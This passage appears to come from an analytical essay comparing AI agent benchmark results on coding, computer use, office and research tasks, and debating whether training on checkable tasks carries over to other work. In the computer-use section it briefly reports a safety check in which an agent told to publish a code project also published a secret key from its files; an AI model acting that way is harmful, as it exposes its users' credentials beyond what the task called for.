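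Terminal-Bench evaluates coding agents by giving them a command line in a container and running tests on the result. In June, R&D World (2026) collected developers' self-reported scores on version 2.1, which ranged from 82.7% to 88.0%. By autumn, Snorkel AI was listing versions 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1, with best scores of 42.7%, 64.8% and 65.8%. The versions contain different tasks, so these scores don't form a trend, but one version evidently became too easy for models within months. SWE-bench scores are less useful because many of the problems turned out to be faulty.

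Some newer coding benchmarks are meant to measure qualities that ordinary tests miss. The best model reaches 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which counts only solutions rated tasteful, and about 32% on SlopCode Bench, where the requirements keep changing. The conditions predict lower scores on these qualities, though the tasks may simply be harder.

### Computer use

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One of them closely resembles the invoice job. The agent has to submit an expense claim by reading a policy document, finding receipts in a mailbox, matching them to bank charges and looking up an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency.

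Making such tasks repeatable took a lot of work. The developers built 31 websites, including a bank and a mailbox, and a simulated user with limited knowledge. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. The developers also had a language model propose tasks, but used its proposals only for ideas because they had unrealistic files, unrelated steps strung together and loopholes in the scoring.

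Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Programs check most of them, and a model's judgement accounts for 11.5% of the total score. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes. According to Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

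Later scores are higher but hard to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks the benchmark, says that a second release in August changed the tasks and grading, and that some companies report only the partial score.

| Model | Source of the score | Full completion | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers, June | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
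| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on an offline subset of the tasks | Not given | 72.6% |

The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at every effort setting without explanation. The two sets of runs may use different releases of the benchmark. The higher score, 44.33%, equals 43 out of 97, so that run may not have covered all 108 tasks. If the missing 11 counted as failures, the score would be 39.8%, close to the 39.6% that Vellum relays from Anthropic's table. Full completion has therefore risen from 20.6% to somewhere between 31% and 44% in a few months. OpenAI also reports that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task in its simulations, compared with 75 for Sol.

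This progress fits the prediction, but the comparison with the original OSWorld fits it less well, because both benchmarks run in resettable copies with automatic scoring. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a checked version of the original. The main difference is that the original tasks are shorter, taking a person about two minutes. Even within the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes and none over 163 minutes. Agents also spent less than 7% of their actions noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Long tasks are still hard for agents, even though the three conditions make it possible to train for them.

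The scores also don't measure some of the harm that agents do. In a separate safety check, an agent told to publish a code project also published a secret key stored in one of its files. In a real environment, rather than a copy, that error would be hard to undo.

### Freelance and office projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including product animations, architectural drawings and small games. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

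In the same month, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons. In both tests, people compared the agents' work with paid human work, so the scoring method can't explain much of the gap. The freelance projects were about four times as long as the GDPval tasks, and many required video or 3D software that agents used badly. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents and slides, and their requests contain all the context. The *Remote Labor Index* figure is also a year old, and its agents predate every model in the OSWorld table.

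Agents' Last Exam, a more recent benchmark, has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, which agents carry out in real software (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Programs and model judges compare the results with hidden reference answers. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed 26.7% of tasks. Snorkel AI lists 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 1.1, but the version and set-up differ from those in the other tests, so some of the rise may not come from better agents.

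IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the exam's partial-credit measure, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI made the comparison itself, and Fable's score covers 113 of the 122 tasks. On a test about real spreadsheets and reports, the new model answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts. Agents are evidently improving quickly at office work with a clear right answer too.

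### Research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers may be hard on a paper that handles their own question differently. But comparing the parts of each project is still informative, because the same agent did both. It succeeded at the engineering, where a program either runs or fails, and fell short where experts had to judge whether the result was worth having. A model trained only on tasks set by other people also gets little practice at choosing a question.

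According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), OpenAI's own figures also show that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed human intervention. If agents succeed on 60% of such tasks, for example, they complete fewer than 30% without help. The article doesn't show how much help each task needed, which could have ranged from a single clarification to rewriting half the code.

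### Trained agents against hand-built workflows

The conditions also imply that training should replace hand-built workflows first in work whose results can be checked. The best direct comparison is in competitive programming. OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra programming training and a hand-built procedure. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem, ran them on sample tests and model-written tests, and used a scoring formula to choose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. OpenAI estimated that submitting candidates at random would have scored 156.

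OpenAI's next model, o3, later scored 396 points on the same problems, enough for a gold medal, using only a simple rule to choose which attempts to submit. During training, o3 had learned to check a fast program by writing a slower, simpler one and comparing their answers, which replaced part of the hand-built testing. OpenAI had also trained o3 much more, so the result doesn't rule out that the procedure would have raised its score further.

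Deep-research systems show a similar pattern, but with larger confounds. On GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and reading files, OpenAI's Deep Research answered about 67% correctly in February 2025. Within days, Hugging Face reached 55% with an open scaffold around o1, which had not been trained for this work. The best earlier open scaffold had reached 46%. OpenAI trained Deep Research end to end on browsing, but it also started from o3, a stronger model than o1.

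A few months later Anthropic reported the opposite result for a scaffold around its own trained models. A system in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 beat a single Opus 4 by 90% on Anthropic's internal research test. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that token use explained most of the differences in performance on a related test. This scaffold mostly adds computation, so the result fits Sutton's argument better than it fits the case against scaffolds.

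In software repair, hand-built workflows did better at first. In 2024, Agentless solved 32% of a subset of SWE-bench problems by locating the fault, writing patches and testing them in a fixed order. The open-source agents that chose their own steps solved fewer. mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python and has no fixed order of steps, but by late 2025 it solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified with the strongest models. The problem sets differ, but the newer models clearly needed less structure.

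### Whether scaffolds still help the strongest models

METR found in early 2026 that the commercial harnesses Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over its own simple ones on its time-horizon tasks. Other tests from 2026 show gains, including BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web. According to R&D World, Claude Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly alone and 93.3% with several agents working together, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. Using several agents cut errors by 44% for Mythos 5 and 27% for Opus 4.8.

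Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, tested a scaffold that divides the work among three roles:

1. A manager, which cannot touch the computer, keeps a record of what the task requires and what is already done. It writes one small assignment at a time.
2. An executor starts with a fresh context and carries out the assignment using Claude Code.
3. An auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager marks something as done only if the auditor has confirmed it.

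The scaffold contains no knowledge about particular tasks. It supplies the checking that agents on OSWorld 2.0 mostly neglect.

| Test and model | Without the scaffold | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WeaveBench (mixed screen, terminal and browser work), Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

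The gain on Terminal-Bench, where models have probably had the most relevant training, is much smaller than the gain on WeaveBench, as the conditions predict. But Ma and colleagues tested their own scaffold, and the OSWorld figures for Qwen represent only three and nine tasks. The baseline for that row comes from the benchmark's developers, whose agent worked through the screen, while the scaffold could also send assignments directly to a command line. Opus 4.7 also wasn't the strongest model available.

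Steel.dev also lists Simular's agent Sai, which combines learned models with programmed logic. Sai had a partial score of 73.0% on OSWorld 2.0, slightly above the 70.6% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, but it fully completed only 28.25% of tasks. Simular helped create the benchmark and reported the score itself. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, most of the help comes from general work such as keeping records and checking results. Rules about particular tasks, like the fixed matching rule for invoices, seem to matter much less for strong models.

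### Other explanations for the pattern

The order of progress roughly matches the prediction, but coding had other advantages. Companies pay for coding tools, and the people who build models write code all day, so they notice mistakes quickly. Commercial demand can't be the main explanation, though, because scores rose most in research-level mathematics, where few customers pay for solutions. Agents have improved more slowly in bookkeeping and customer service, which have enormous markets.

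Spending is harder to separate from the conditions. Laboratories spend more on training for coding partly because coding tasks are cheap to copy and score, so the conditions may act partly through spending. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, expects spending on environments to stay around a tenth of what laboratories spend on the computing to train in them. A company can buy more computing faster than it can organise many more experts. If he is right, work that needs expert-made tasks will stay behind even when the money is available.

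Greenblatt also argues against expecting a sudden jump once laboratories get better environments. He thinks better environments already drove much of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so they are part of the existing trend. METR later estimated that progress has sped up, but the faster pace could have causes other than better environments.

The amount of pretraining text is a stronger rival explanation. The internet has huge amounts of code and mathematics, with explanations, and almost nothing about how one firm handles its invoices. Snorkel AI's benchmarks allow a rough test, because they all use the same kind of score in simulated settings. The best models pass 46.0% of legal tasks, 30.5% of insurance underwriting tasks, 25.1% of finance tasks and 18.4% of tasks in revenue operations (running a company's sales systems). The best result on Snorkel's agentic coding test is 47.6%, barely above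 law. Since a developer can copy, reset and score all of these tasks, the conditions can't explain the differences. The amount of public text could explain them, because courts publish their decisions but companies don't publish their sales records. The tasks may also differ in difficulty.

Text alone isn't enough either, as GPT-5's early deaths in NetHack showed. Text and the conditions probably reinforce each other, because prior knowledge makes a model's first attempts more useful to score. But nobody has varied one while holding the other constant across these four kinds of work.

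The remaining rival explanation is that benchmarks are biased towards tasks that are easy to score, as Naam also pointed out. Greenblatt likewise expects scores on easily checked tasks to run ahead of real usefulness. GDPval is the best evidence against a complete divide between work that programs can score and work that people have to judge, because experts judge its finished work and the leading model's score still rose by more than 20 points within months. The prediction therefore has to be weaker. Agents improve faster where programs can score the work, but they also improve where people have to judge it, at least when the request contains all the context.

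### Whether training on checkable tasks improves the rest

Even if the conditions determine where training works, they would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. A simple way to express this is

t = (gain on tasks outside the training) / (gain on the tasks practised)

Suppose training raises a model's score from 40% to 70% on coding and from 50% to 53% on letters to suppliers. Then t, the gain on letters divided by the gain on coding, is 3/30, or 0.1. If t is usually close to 1, a lab can train on code and get decent letters with little extra work. If it is close to 0, somebody has to build an environment and a grader for every kind of work.

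The founders of Mechanize expect that enough variety in training environments will solve the problem. In a July 2025 essay on the coming "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning, they compared current training with the years before GPT-3, when developers adapted each language model to one narrow task. GPT-3 could do new tasks from a few examples because its pretraining text was so large and varied. They estimated that a similar result in reinforcement learning would require tasks that would take people roughly 10,000 years in total. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this view. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argued in May 2025 that even if algorithms stopped improving, the existing ones could automate most white-collar work within about five years, given enough of the right data.

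In some experiments, gains from training carried over to other kinds of tasks. Huan and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on mathematics in two ways. With reinforcement learning, its gains carried over to other subjects, while training it to copy worked solutions often made it worse at those subjects. The office agents trained on WorkForge's generated tasks improved on GDPval and APEX, whose tasks were written by people. On Agents' Last Exam, the base model's pass rate rose from 3.8% to 12.4%. The model that had already been through agent training gained less, rising from 14.3% to 17.1%.

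These studies tested transfer to tasks that people could still score, and often to tasks much like those in training. They are better evidence that general working habits carry over, such as reading the documentation first, checking results and trying another approach after a failure. Those habits would also help an agent handle invoices, but the same training may not teach it to predict how a long-standing supplier will react to a letter.

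Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at the same problems. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems with hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. That would still be valuable for office work, but it would add few abilities that the models lacked after pretraining.

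*Post-Training for Reasoning Is Not Post-Training for Agents*, a researcher's blog post, makes the narrower complaint that inventors of most new training methods demonstrate them on mathematics, where attempts are short and answers are checkable, then claim benefits for agents. The post cites a study in which training a student model to learn from a teacher model worked poorly on long agent tasks, and suggests that small differences between the two add up over many steps. It also warns that rewarding good intermediate steps may improve those steps without improving the final answer. The author acknowledges having run too few experiments to be sure.

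Greenblatt doubted that a better way to judge mathematical proofs would help much with judging software. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which people had to grade. OpenAI was said to have made an advance in checking such work. Greenblatt thought the advance was probably real, but guessed that outside mathematics it was worth less than three months of ordinary progress.

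Critics who want continual learning object instead that an agent has to keep learning after its release, whatever it practised before. Sutton and Javed hold this view, and so does Dwarkesh Patel. In June 2025 Patel compared the present method to teaching the saxophone by sending the student away after the first mistake, writing down instructions and handing them to a new student who has never played. A human employee is useful after six months mainly because she has learned how the firm works. In December 2025 he added that laboratories would not need to buy an environment for every office program if their models were about to learn on the job as people do.

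In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever gave a related explanation for why models do better on tests than in use. He compared a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and asked whether that student would have a better career than one who practised for 100 hours and did well. He thinks models generalise much worse than people, and that more practice of the same kind hides the problem.

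Those who expect simulators to be enough can reply that developers can train agents to learn on the job. An environment could contain a firm's past correspondence and a manager who mentions once, in passing, that two euros don't matter. The grader could then check whether the agent applies the rule three weeks later. The agent would keep the lesson in its notes, so its parameters wouldn't need to change. The agents that kept a searchable log in NetHack improved over a series of games in roughly this way.

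An agent's notes work well for rules that fit in a sentence. They work less well for what a bookkeeper has learned about a supplier from twenty years of phone calls, because she could not write most of it down. A firm could measure how much this matters by having an agent do the same four quarters of accounts with and without its notes, and comparing both results with a new bookkeeper's work over the same year.
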